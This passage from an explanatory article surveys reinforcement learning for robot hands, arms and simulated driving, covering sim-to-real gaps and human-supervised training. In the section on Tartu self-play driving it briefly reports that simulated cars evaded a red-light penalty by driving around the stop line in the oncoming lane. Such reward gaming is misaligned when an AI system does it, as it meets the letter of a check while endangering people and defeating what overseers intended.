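The block task gives the best comparison of the two kinds of randomisation. Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones, and counted how many times in a row it turned the block to the requested position, up to 50.

| Policy for the block | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 2018 policy and results | 43.4 | 18.8 |
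| The same policy, on the 2019 equipment | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges, new policy | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time as the new policy | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with equal training time had almost the same score in simulation, but on the real hand one scored about five times as high as the other. All the simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, so they favoured the policy that had trained on those ranges and did not reveal that it would fail on the robot. The best policy's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because its average of 32.0 comes from ten trials and has a standard error of 6.4. That policy also trained for much longer and on more machines, so only part of the improvement from 2.7 to 32.0 comes from the automatic method.

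A successful transfer can be fragile, as the first two rows show. The 2018 policy originally averaged 18.8 turns, but only 4.0 when retested after the team changed the hand and the rest of the equipment. The new policy with manually chosen ranges did no better. The engineers had tuned the ranges to match the hardware in 2018 but didn't do so this time.

The team tested each policy ten times on the same random competition scramble. They started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up correctly. The sequence takes 17 flips and 26 face rotations, and hardly any scrambles need that many rotations. The best policy completed the sequence in 2 of its 10 trials. In 6 trials it completed at least half, which is equivalent to solving a scramble that needs 15 face rotations. With so few trials, the success rates are very uncertain; 2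 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Automatic randomisation alone helped only a little with the cube. After two weeks of training on a quarter of the usual computing power, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 successful moves, and the one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8. Neither completed half the sequence in any trial. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves, but it had trained for months at full scale while the team kept improving the simulator and the network.

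The researchers also tested the hand with a rubber glove on it, with some of its fingers tied together, and while they poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several moves under each condition, although the team did not measure how much worse it did.

### What the announcement left out

OpenAI's announcement gave the 60% and 20% success rates and listed a cube with built-in sensors among its prototypes, but did not say that the rates depended on that cube. The sensors measured the angle of each face and sent the readings to the policy by Bluetooth. When the policy had to rely on the cameras for these angles, it completed half the sequence in 2 trials out of 10 and the whole sequence in none. Even then, the cube had a corner cut out of each centre sticker, because otherwise a single image can't show how far a face has turned. The paper clearly reports both sets of results.

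Irpan, who had earlier criticised Go-Explore, objected to this omission. Other critics focused on the use of Kociemba's algorithm, because OpenAI's video described a robot learning by trial and error without mentioning that a separate program chose the moves. Irpan agreed that this would confuse viewers but thought it hardly mattered for robotics. He is right about that, because computers could already solve the puzzle easily and the difficult part was handling the cube. The sensors matter much more, because they did part of the real-world task for the hand.

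His other criticism concerns the method itself. OpenAI wrote that automatic randomisation "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". Irpan pointed out how much work had gone into making the model accurate. For the 2018 hand, the team had fitted 264 values to measurements of the real one. For the cube, they added simulated tendons and pulleys and recalibrated the hand's movements, which raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. They also had to round the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because with sharp edges it jammed too easily. (Irpan's post says that the automatic ranges never narrow, but the published algorithm does narrow them when performance falls.)

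Irpan argues that randomisation can only vary what the simulator already contains. If a simulator has no magnetism, varying the friction and mass of two magnets will never teach a policy how they move. Engineers can add magnetism once they notice it is missing, but effects nobody has thought of are more worrying. OpenAI's results fit this view. Broader randomisation ranges clearly helped, but they started from a carefully calibrated hand, and the team does not report what happens without one.

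Transfer is easier when engineers have good equations for the physics. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity, and a controller has to adjust the coils thousands of times a second. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that they had trained a neural network in simulation to control all 19 coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne, then used it on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in a range of shapes and maintained two plasmas at once. The simulator used well-tested equations for the magnetic fields but was less reliable under some conditions, so the researchers varied its uncertain values and used penalties to keep the network away from states where they did not trust the simulator. OpenAI could not avoid contact forces in this way, because a hand has to touch a cube to turn it.

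### Robot arms and a humanoid in 2026

For simple tasks, training in simulation now takes little time or hardware. In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) trained policies for a small robot arm in 15 minutes per task on one consumer graphics card. The eight tasks ranged from reaching for a cube to stacking it on a can. The policies succeeded in 96% of simulated attempts and 91% of real ones. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the simulated figure averages five training runs and the real one uses only the best run for each task. The policies still needed domain randomisation. Without random colour changes in the training images, the arm succeeded in only 73% of real attempts, because slight changes in the room's lighting caused errors.

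*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program instead of a neural network policy. An AI coding agent writes the program, runs it in a simulator, studies a record of what went wrong and revises the program. The system builds the simulator from a recording of one successful demonstration on a real robot. A person confirms what counts as success, but nobody has to design the simulator or reset it. Sun and colleagues then ran the finished programs unchanged on four robots.

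| Robot | Source | Tasks | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a small arm | Almuzairee and Christensen | 8 | 96% | 91% |
| xTrainer, two arms | Sun and colleagues | 8 | 97% | 91% |
| Franka, two arms | Sun and colleagues | 8 | 96% | 95% |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms | Sun and colleagues | 8 | 80% | 76% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | Sun and colleagues | 4 | 84% | 33% |

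The robots with a fixed base did nearly as well in reality as in simulation, while the humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40 real attempts. In the simulator, its lower body was fixed in place. On the real robot, a separate controller shifted the base whenever the arms moved, and the program did not correct for this. The simulator left out an effect entirely, as in Irpan's magnet example, so practising with different weights or friction would not have helped.

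Most of the arm tasks involve picking up, moving or stacking rigid objects, so their results do not show that the gap has closed for a hand like OpenAI's. Gripping a cube firmly with an arm depends much less on exact contact forces than rolling it over and turning one face with fingers.

### Errors that practice does not reveal

Sun and colleagues also put errors into their simulators to see which ones mattered. They ran programs that worked in the correct simulator in faulty ones, and counted a program as broken if it succeeded in at most half of its attempts. Making the objects 10% to 20% larger broke the program in 12 of 18 cases, and lowering the table by 2 centimetres broke it in 3 of 6, so a success rate from a simulator with the wrong geometry is a poor guide to reality. Reducing friction to 30% of its usual value didn't break any programs.

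Practising in a faulty simulator usually did less harm. Most programs that the coding agent revised there also worked in the correct simulator, because the agent had learned to position the gripper from camera images instead of using fixed heights. One exception was a cup-stacking program whose first version happened to release the cup at the right height when the simulated table was 2 centimetres too low. It succeeded in 98% of practice attempts, so the agent did not discover that it needed fixing. Three separate runs of this practice produced programs that succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time in the correct simulator, compared with 96% after practice in the correct simulator.

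To catch such faults, Sun and colleagues replay the recorded demonstration in the simulator before practice begins. If the simulated gripper misses an object that the real one picked up, there is a fault. This check and a comparison of the objects' outlines together caught 13 of the 16 geometric errors that had broken a program. The check can't detect wrong masses or friction, so the agent practises with random values for those. For one task, this raised the success rate with an object three times as heavy from 10% to 100%. The program still failed every time with a drawer three times as heavy, since opening it would have required a different way of pulling.

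### Adding a few real trials

OpenAI had a rule that the policy should learn nothing from the real hand. Irpan thought this was wasteful, because even a little real data can reveal effects that nobody knew to simulate. He thought rich simulators and enormous computing power might eventually be enough, or randomised simulation might only ever be preparation for learning from real data. The results from fixed arms suggest that simulation can already be enough for simple tasks with rigid objects. For harder tasks, recent projects have combined simulation with some experience from the real robot.

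In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared practice in simulation with practice on the real robot. For each of five tasks, such as inserting a peg or tightening a bottle cap, they first trained a policy to imitate 60 real demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning, either on the real robot or in a simulator that an AI agent had built from videos of the scene. Both used the same amount of data. In 30 real trials per task, the policies trained only by imitation succeeded 53% of the time on average. Practice on the real robot raised this to 85%, and practice in simulation raised it to 91%. Practice in simulation did better on four tasks and equally well on the fifth, although some differences were only one or two trials.

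Practice in a simulated copy can work better than practice in the real world. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the simulator could place the objects in many more positions within the same amount of data. The copy also has to be right about whatever matters for the task. For an assembly task, another system had reconstructed the gears without their teeth. A policy that practised with those gears succeeded in 40% of real attempts, slightly worse than the 43% it had started with.

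*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used real trials to correct both the simulator and the robot's behaviour. An AI coding agent first develops a collection of control routines in a rough simulator. It then gets five attempts at each task on the real robot, about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, the agent adjusts the simulator until it reproduces what happened, tests several possible repairs in simulation and chooses one for the next attempt.

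The researchers first tested this process with a second simulator in place of the real robot. On a barcode-scanning task, the routines the agent had developed in the first simulator almost never worked in the second, but improved sharply after one attempt and one repair. On the real robot, the finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 trials at moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. Another method that trained in simulation and made no real attempts succeeded in 2 of 30. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the five attempts may not account for the whole difference. A person had to reset the scene between attempts.

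## Learning to drive by self-play in simulated traffic

Unlike a failed attempt at folding a towel, a failed left turn across traffic can kill people, so nobody lets a car learn to drive on public roads from random actions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple by trial and error on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, in traffic where copies of the same policy controlled the other road users. This came to about 9,500 years of driving, roughly a fifth of OpenAI Five's playing time.

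In one test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, or nearly a year of continuous driving, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. Some could merge after about 48 years of driving, and all merged reliably after about 950. For comparison, people in the United States drive an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

### The Gigaflow simulator

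The simulator, Gigaflow, leaves out nearly everything a driver sees. Roads are flat polygons, and vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are rectangles. The policy receives numbers rather than camera images. These describe its own speed and position, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the location, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 ways to change its acceleration.

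Eight graphics processors ran 38,400 copies of this world at once, each with up to 150 agents. A full training run took less than ten days. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000. The agents drove to random destinations on eight maps with a total of only 136 km of road. The team stretched and flipped these maps to make 128 versions.

Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns little from it. The team trained with PPO but discarded every step where the outcome was almost exactly what the network had predicted. This removed about 80% of the data and made training 2.3 times as fast. A fleet of real cars would also record mostly uneventful driving, but it would have to spend time and fuel collecting that data before any of it could be discarded.

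### Many drivers from one network

AlphaStar's league got its variety of opponents from separately trained agents. Gigaflow uses a single network and gives each driver different rewards. A driver that hits another road user, for example, receives

$$-(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where v is its speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3, fixed for the trial. At 5 metres per second, a driver with α = 0.2 loses 0.7 points, less than the 1 point it earns for reaching a waypoint. A driver with α = 3 loses 3.5. The team also randomised the penalties for running red lights, leaving the road and uncomfortable acceleration, so some drivers were cautious and a few drove against the traffic.

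The network received the settings of the driver it controlled but not those of the others, so it had to learn to handle any of them. Up to 5% of drivers also occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. This is domain randomisation applied to other drivers' behaviour as well as to the physics of the car. Once the network was trained, the researchers could make it drive carefully by giving it cautious settings.

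They also had to work around discounting, which makes drivers impatient. They kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, because with longer waits even a driver facing a large penalty for running the light might have gained by doing so. The trained policy still handled longer lights in the tests.

### Results without human driving data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier systems on all three, even though each of those systems was trained or hand-built for its benchmark.

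| Benchmark | Test | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes that start from recorded traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Short scenes that start from recorded traffic | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The team devised the combined Waymax score itself, but the policy also had a much lower collision rate on Waymax than its rivals. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In many of the others, two road users already overlapped when the scene began.

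The paper describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers", which is too generous. The recordings supply the starting positions in nuPlan and Waymax, and in Waymax also the other cars' paths. A formula called the Intelligent Driver Model then decides how fast the other cars go. Its acceleration is

$$a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would like, s the gap to the car ahead and s* a safe gap. The car speeds up on an empty road and brakes when it gets too close to something. It does not hesitate at a junction or wave someone through, so these tests say little about how the policy would get along with people who do.

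In another test, all the cars used the trained policy with cautious settings, and each averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is over three times the distance human drivers average between police-reported crashes, but the simulated cars shared the road only with cars using the same policy and cautious settings.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested the policy only in simulation and left out most of the perception problem.

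### Two conventions that are equally good in self-play

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so self-play can aim for a strategy that works regardless of the opponent's habits. Drivers, however, mostly want to avoid each other, and a policy learned through self-play can fail with a person who is trying to cooperate.

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road without markings, and each has to swerve to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and earn 1 point each. Otherwise they collide and lose 5 points each. Let q be the share of cars that go right. The expected rewards are

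$$\text{right: } q - 5(1-q) = 6q - 5, \qquad \text{left: } (1-q) - 5q = 1 - 6q$$

Going right is better whenever more than half of cars go right. If 51% of cars happen to go right early in training, self-play will push them all to the right, and if 49% do, it will push them all to the left. Both populations end with a perfect average of 1 point, so self-play gives no reason to prefer either. But in a country where people keep right, a car trained to go right still earns 1 point per meeting, while one trained to go left loses 5. Further self-play can't correct this, because in a population that always goes left, any car that tries going right will crash.

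*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports an experiment with the same rewards for reaching a goal and for colliding. Ten agents moved around a grid, and across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Adding 20 observations of an existing group's behaviour to self-play was enough for new agents to learn that group's convention.

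Engineers can easily specify which side of the road cars should use, and Gigaflow rewards driving in the lane's direction. Customs about who goes first are harder to specify. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) found that separate training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which cars gave way in different orders at the same intersection.

### An attempt to prepare for a real city

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to use it in a real car. They set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one case, so the cars had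 learned to negotiate without learning the give-way rule that people in Tartu expect them to follow.

The team had not rewarded giving way at these lines, partly because it had no general way to calculate whether a car had done so. It did penalise crossing a red light's stop line, and some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators define running a light differently.

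These policies were much weaker than Gigaflow's, scoring between 17 and 30 on the CARLA tests where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. They had about a tenth as many parameters, and the one the team tested at junctions had only 57 years of practice. Gigaflow might have done better at the same junctions, but a policy would not learn from greater scale alone which of two workable customs local people use. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies are not ready for real traffic, and suggest more explicit rewards or some human data.

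### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, took the second route. They object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. Their own policy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road. To supply the missing customs, they trained a small network τ to imitate human drivers, and penalised the policy π for departing from it. In each situation o, the penalty is proportional to

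$$D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The divergence is large when the policy rarely takes an action that people often take. In the narrow-road example, suppose the imitating network goes right 95% of the time. A policy that goes right 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that goes left 99% of the time has a divergence of about 4.2. The two conventions are no longer equally good, even though the penalty contains no rule about sides of the road. AlphaStar was trained with a similar penalty to keep its play close to that of humans.

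With about 63 years of self-play and no human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes where the other road users replayed recorded human movements. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving had a rate of 1.6%. The human data also reduced the share of policy-caused collisions with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, from 23% to 2%.

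So human driving data may be most useful for choosing among the many ways of driving that self-play can find, while simulation supplies nearly all the practice. But the replayed people in the test follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so it doesn't measure how a driver would respond to a car that hesitates or cuts in. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the policies that used human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results carry over to real roads.

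### From rectangles to camera images

A car on the road also has to detect other vehicles before it can give way to them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that draws the world from the driver's viewpoint, with plain boxes for vehicles. Training a large image network by trial and error would have been too slow, so they first trained a small policy on lists of numbers, as in Gigaflow. This policy then taught the image network, which drove all the cars in the simulation and learned to copy what the small policy would have done in each situation. Finally, they retrained only the part of the network that processes images, using matched pairs of simulated and real pictures.

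On HUGSIM, a test with realistic images, this policy slightly outscored the best competing method trained on human driving, but it completed only about half of the route on average. The approach is a plausible way to add cameras to self-play, but its results are far from those of Gigaflow, which receives every position directly.

### How Waymo uses simulation

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has recordings from its own cars. An engineer can replay a drive and have new software control the car, but the replay is reliable only while the software does roughly what the car originally did. If the car now brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may drive into it. The recording also doesn't show the road from the car's new position.

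In February, Waymo (2026) announced a learned world model that fills in what the recording lacks. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and generates both camera images and lidar (the cars' laser distance measurements). Engineers can continue a recorded drive along a different route, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. They can also move other road users, alter the road layout or traffic lights, and change the weather with a written instruction.

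The model can also simulate events that Waymo's cars have seldom or never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant. Waymo says its software has driven billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million real driverless miles at the time. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't say how much of the virtual driving trained the software and how much only tested it.

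It also doesn't measure how closely the generated scenes match real ones. A model may learn from videos what an elephant looks like without learning how an elephant reacts to an approaching car. Similarly, the model generates a reckless driver's next move, which may not match what a real driver would do.

### What real roads still have to supply

Only real traffic can show how people respond to a driverless car, and whether its sensors, maps and software work together. Waymo's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, about a quarter of the distance Gigaflow simulated in under ten days. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

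These figures are for Waymo's complete system, including its sensors and everything it learned from real driving, so they are not evidence that self-play alone would be safe. The cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Rare events are slow to check this way. Through March, over about 220 million miles in the five areas, Waymo's safety dashboard showed 47 fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark, a 94% reduction. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Three crashes are too few to show which kinds of dangerous situation the software handles badly, so engineers have to rely on simulation for most of that work. People are also injured during real-world checks. The reduction in injury-causing crashes through June implies that roughly 185 still happened, including some that other drivers caused.

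## Robots trained on real hardware: hours of practice with people watching

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took 4.9 million games. A robot that attempted a task once a minute, day and night, would need more than nine years to make as many attempts. Several recent systems have still learned to insert computer parts, fold towels and hang up tools within hours on real robots. They need only hundreds or thousands of trials per task, but people show them what to do, steer them away from damage and put the objects back.

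### Playing a video game through a camera

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) measured how much physical equipment alone slows learning. They trained DQN, the Atari program that served as a comparison for EfficientZero, on Breakout for 10 million steps in each of three set-ups. The first was an ordinary simulation. In the second, the program saw the game through a camera pointed at a screen, but the game still waited for each action. In the third, the program also had to press keys through an electronic keyboard while the game ran at normal speed.

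| Set-up | Training time | Best average score in training | Test score, relative to a human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 263.2 | 1,161% |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 days | 18.8 | 65% |
| Camera and keyboard, real time | 19.1 days | 17.1 | 49% |

The simulation ran nearly 400 steps a second, while the full physical set-up ran about six, partly because each key press lasted 116 milliseconds, as long as an average person's.

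The program also learned much less per step in the physical set-ups. Most of this drop appeared as soon as the camera replaced the clean image, so blur, reflections and flicker probably did more harm than real-time play. Zhou and colleagues trained only one agent per set-up, and the small difference between the two physical ones may be due to chance. The agent trained in simulation scored only about 2% of the human level in the full physical set-up.

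This is still an easy kind of real-world learning. The game restarts itself and reports its score by cable, and losing does no damage.

### Google's robot arms

Google first dealt with the slowness of real trials by running many robot arms at once. By 2016, Levine and colleagues had collected about 900,000 attempts to pick objects out of a bin. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a successor, *QT-Opt*, on 580,000 grasps that seven arms made over four months. They report a total of about 800 robot hours, or about five seconds per grasp. That seems short for an attempt of up to 20 movements, so the figure may mean hours per arm.

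QT-Opt learns a value function Q, which estimates how likely a movement is to end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, it scores 64 random candidates, keeps the best six, draws 64 more that resemble those and carries out the best of the new ones. An untrained policy would rarely have picked anything up, so a hand-written program chose the movements at first and succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts. The learned policy took over once it succeeded in 50% of attempts.

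The arms could do most of this work unattended. After each attempted grasp, the arm dropped anything it had picked up back into the bin, and software compared camera images to check whether the grasp had succeeded. Staff replaced the objects every four hours during the workday and left the arms alone at night and on weekends.

Trained only on the stored grasps, QT-Opt picked up objects it had never handled in 87% of attempts, compared with 78% for the older system. Another 28,000 grasps with the latest policy raised its success rate to 96%, so less than 5% more data removed about two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new grasps corrected overoptimistic estimates, the same fault that Jeen found in agents trained only on recordings.

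### How months became hours

Each QT-Opt experiment reused the data from earlier ones. This works because the rule for Q from the background section holds no matter who or what chose the action, so the robot can learn from attempts by an old policy or a person. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had to discard nearly all its data after one use.

Reusing data doesn't help a robot that never succeeds. If only success earns a reward and no attempt succeeds, every reward is 0, and a Q of 0 everywhere satisfies the rule. A few human demonstrations solve this problem because they end in success, and training spreads the value of that success backward to the earlier steps.

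Recent systems also save time by starting from pretrained networks, which can already interpret images or even perform the task moderately well. In many, a person takes over when the robot is stuck or about to damage something, which avoids repairs and long stretches of useless practice.

### HIL-SERL, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined these measures in HIL-SERL, a system for one or two robot arms. To train it on a new task, a person goes through these steps:

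1. Choose the cameras and crop their images to the area that matters. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs processes the images.
2. Steer the robot through about ten attempts and label 200 moments as success and 1,000 as failure, which takes around five minutes. A small network learns from these to recognise success, and its verdict becomes the reward.
3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
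4. Let the robot practise. Half of each batch of training data comes from the human data and half from the robot's practice.
5. Watch, and take over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. The system adds these corrections to both sets of data.
6. Intervene less as the robot improves, and stop training once it succeeds reliably.

For tasks that involve contact, a separate controller restrains the arm, so that even random movements are reasonably safe. (The next section covers formal limits on harm during learning.)

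| Task | Practice time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card into a motherboard | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Mount a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
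| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues tested each of these policies 100 times. A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, but the advantage over imitation is far too large to be luck. In most tasks, the imitation policies learned from as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The exceptions were the Jenga task, where they learned from 50 demonstrations instead, and the pan task, where they learned from 200.

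The practice times include pauses and computing. At ten seconds per trial, two hours leave room for about 700 trials at most.

The finished policies also worked faster than the imitation policies, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. Much of the difference comes from discounting, which makes an earlier success worth more. Imitation training doesn't reward speed, so the resulting policies also copy a person's hesitations.

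Luo and colleagues also tested how much the human help contributed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time and inserted the memory card in 48% of trials, but never fitted the dashboard panel.

Too much help can also cause problems. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because Q then becomes too optimistic and training becomes unstable. This is probably because the data then include bad positions followed by success, even though the robot could not have recovered without the person. If the person always takes over just before a collision, the data also contain no collisions, so the robot learns little about how bad they are.

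### RL-100 and π*0.6

Most of HIL-SERL's tasks are short, and many require little wrist rotation. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained robots on eight longer or more varied tasks, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, unscrewing a nut and making orange juice.

Their policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. The policy first learns by imitating demonstrations. The robot then makes a batch of attempts, trains on the stored results and makes another batch with the improved policy. Before accepting an update, the system estimates from the stored data whether the new version is better. In the last stage, the robot learns from live practice with its latest policy. The two stages after imitation both use PPO's clipped formula.

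| Stage | Trials, all tasks | Robot time | Average success afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 804 | 12.5 hours | 68% |
| Training on stored attempts | 3,965 | 45.3 hours | 92% |
| Live practice | 3,037 | 39.5 hours | 100% |

The average was about 12 hours and 1,000 trials per task. Most of the improvement came before live practice, which Lei and colleagues kept short because it requires the most work from people.

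The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials, but most tests had only 50 trials, too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent on a single task. The best evidence of reliability outside the laboratory is a demonstration in a shopping mall, where the robot made juice for customers for about seven hours without a failure.

The policies also handled some changes. The researchers trained the pouring policy with nuts, and it succeeded in 90% of trials with water. When they changed the container, it succeeded in only 60%, even after one to three hours of further training.

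Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, starts from a much more general policy. Its π0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes how the company improved this model with RECAP, a method that uses the robot's own experience. The tasks included making a double espresso with a commercial machine, folding many kinds of laundry and assembling boxes for a factory. To complete a box, the robot had to fold a flat sheet of cardboard, attach a label and place the box in a crate. In another test, the company used RECAP to correct a single fault, folding shirts with the collar facing down. Unlike in HIL-SERL, the model already has general skills, and practice removes particular faults.

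### Learning from one demonstration

Constant supervision is tiring and expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the supervisor with simple geometric rules in AutoSERL, a system they describe in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*.

A person records one demonstration and marks two points on it, one at a safe distance from the target and one where the object is in firm contact with it. During practice, the program compares the arm's position with a short stretch of the demonstration, which moves forward during the trial. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres away, the program steers it to within 5 millimetres, unless that would mean going backward. If the arm makes no progress near the target for 20 steps, the program returns it to the safe point and replays the demonstration from there. Once the robot completes a trial with fewer than ten such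 interventions, the program stops intervening.

AutoSERL learned six tasks in 8 to 45 minutes each, including plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. It then succeeded in all 50 test trials of each task. It learned three of the tasks faster than HIL-SERL, took the same time on two, and took two minutes longer on one.

The trained policy also improved on the person's demonstration, completing the plug task in 54 steps instead of 99. AutoSERL's discount factor is 0.97, so success after 54 steps is worth about four times as much as success after 99.

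Liu and colleagues removed each rule in turn to see what it contributed. Without the rule that returns a stuck arm to safety, the robot did worse than with no guidance, because the steering could push it into positions where it got stuck. When the program never stopped intervening, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined.

AutoSERL's perfect scores come from tests that always began in the same position. In a separate experiment with the plug, the team varied the starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and AutoSERL still did better than an earlier system without corrections. A person also had to label each success. Liu and colleagues say the recovery rule works poorly when a task can go wrong in many ways.

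Walking robots are harder to supervise in this way, because they can fall over or lose sight of what they are handling. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) taught a small humanoid to dribble a soccer ball into a goal using only its own cameras and sensors. Their system learned to predict where the ball was when the robot couldn't see it. With 50 demonstrations and 7,000 actions of practice, the robot scored its first goal after 10 minutes and nine goals in 62 minutes, while a policy without memory scored none. In the final test, the robot scored from all five starting positions, two of them new, but a success rate based on five goals is very uncertain.

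### Who puts the object back?

After every attempt at a goal, a person had to carry Gao and colleagues' robot and ball back to their starting places. A simulated game resets automatically, but resetting a real robot can take as long as the trial itself.

Engineers can reduce the work of resetting by choosing or changing the task. QT-Opt's bin needed almost no resetting, because a dropped object landed among the others, ready for another attempt. Luo and colleagues counted the memory card as inserted before its lock clicked shut, so that the robot could easily pull it out again. They reset some tasks with scripted movements and had people reset others. In AutoSERL's tasks, the robot keeps hold of the object or tool, so moving the arm back usually brings it back too.

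*Reset-free learning* is meant to let the robot reset the task itself between trials. A common approach is to train a second policy to undo what the first one does. For example, one policy inserts a plug, and the other pulls it out and puts it back near its starting position. The two policies take turns, so each trial starts where the last one ended. The robot can then practise without help as long as the plug stays within reach.

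The second policy also has to learn from real trials, and it may learn badly. If it always leaves the plug in the same spot, the first policy gets no practice with other positions. Some methods also use the second policy's value function to predict when the robot is about to enter a state that policy can't undo, and the robot then stops and goes back. But the robot has to learn this prediction too, and it usually gets stuck several times first.

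Even rare accidents limit how long such a robot can work alone. If each trial has a probability p of ending in a state the robot can't undo, it will manage on average

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

trials before somebody has to help. At p = 1% and ten seconds per trial, that is about 17 minutes. To last an eight-hour night on average, the robot would need p to be below about 1 in 2,900.

A second policy can't undo some results, such as juice squeezed from an orange, a wrong crease in a cardboard box, an object that has rolled off the table or a broken gripper. In one of QT-Opt's tests, the robot had to empty a bin without putting anything back, and the last small objects often got stuck in a corner it couldn't reach. A robot can keep practicing after losing one of many objects in a bin, but it has to stop if it loses its only plug. Lei and colleagues still describe resets and recovery as practical bottlenecks,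 and suggest combining learned resets with scripted movements and special fixtures.

### Were the game budgets unnecessary?

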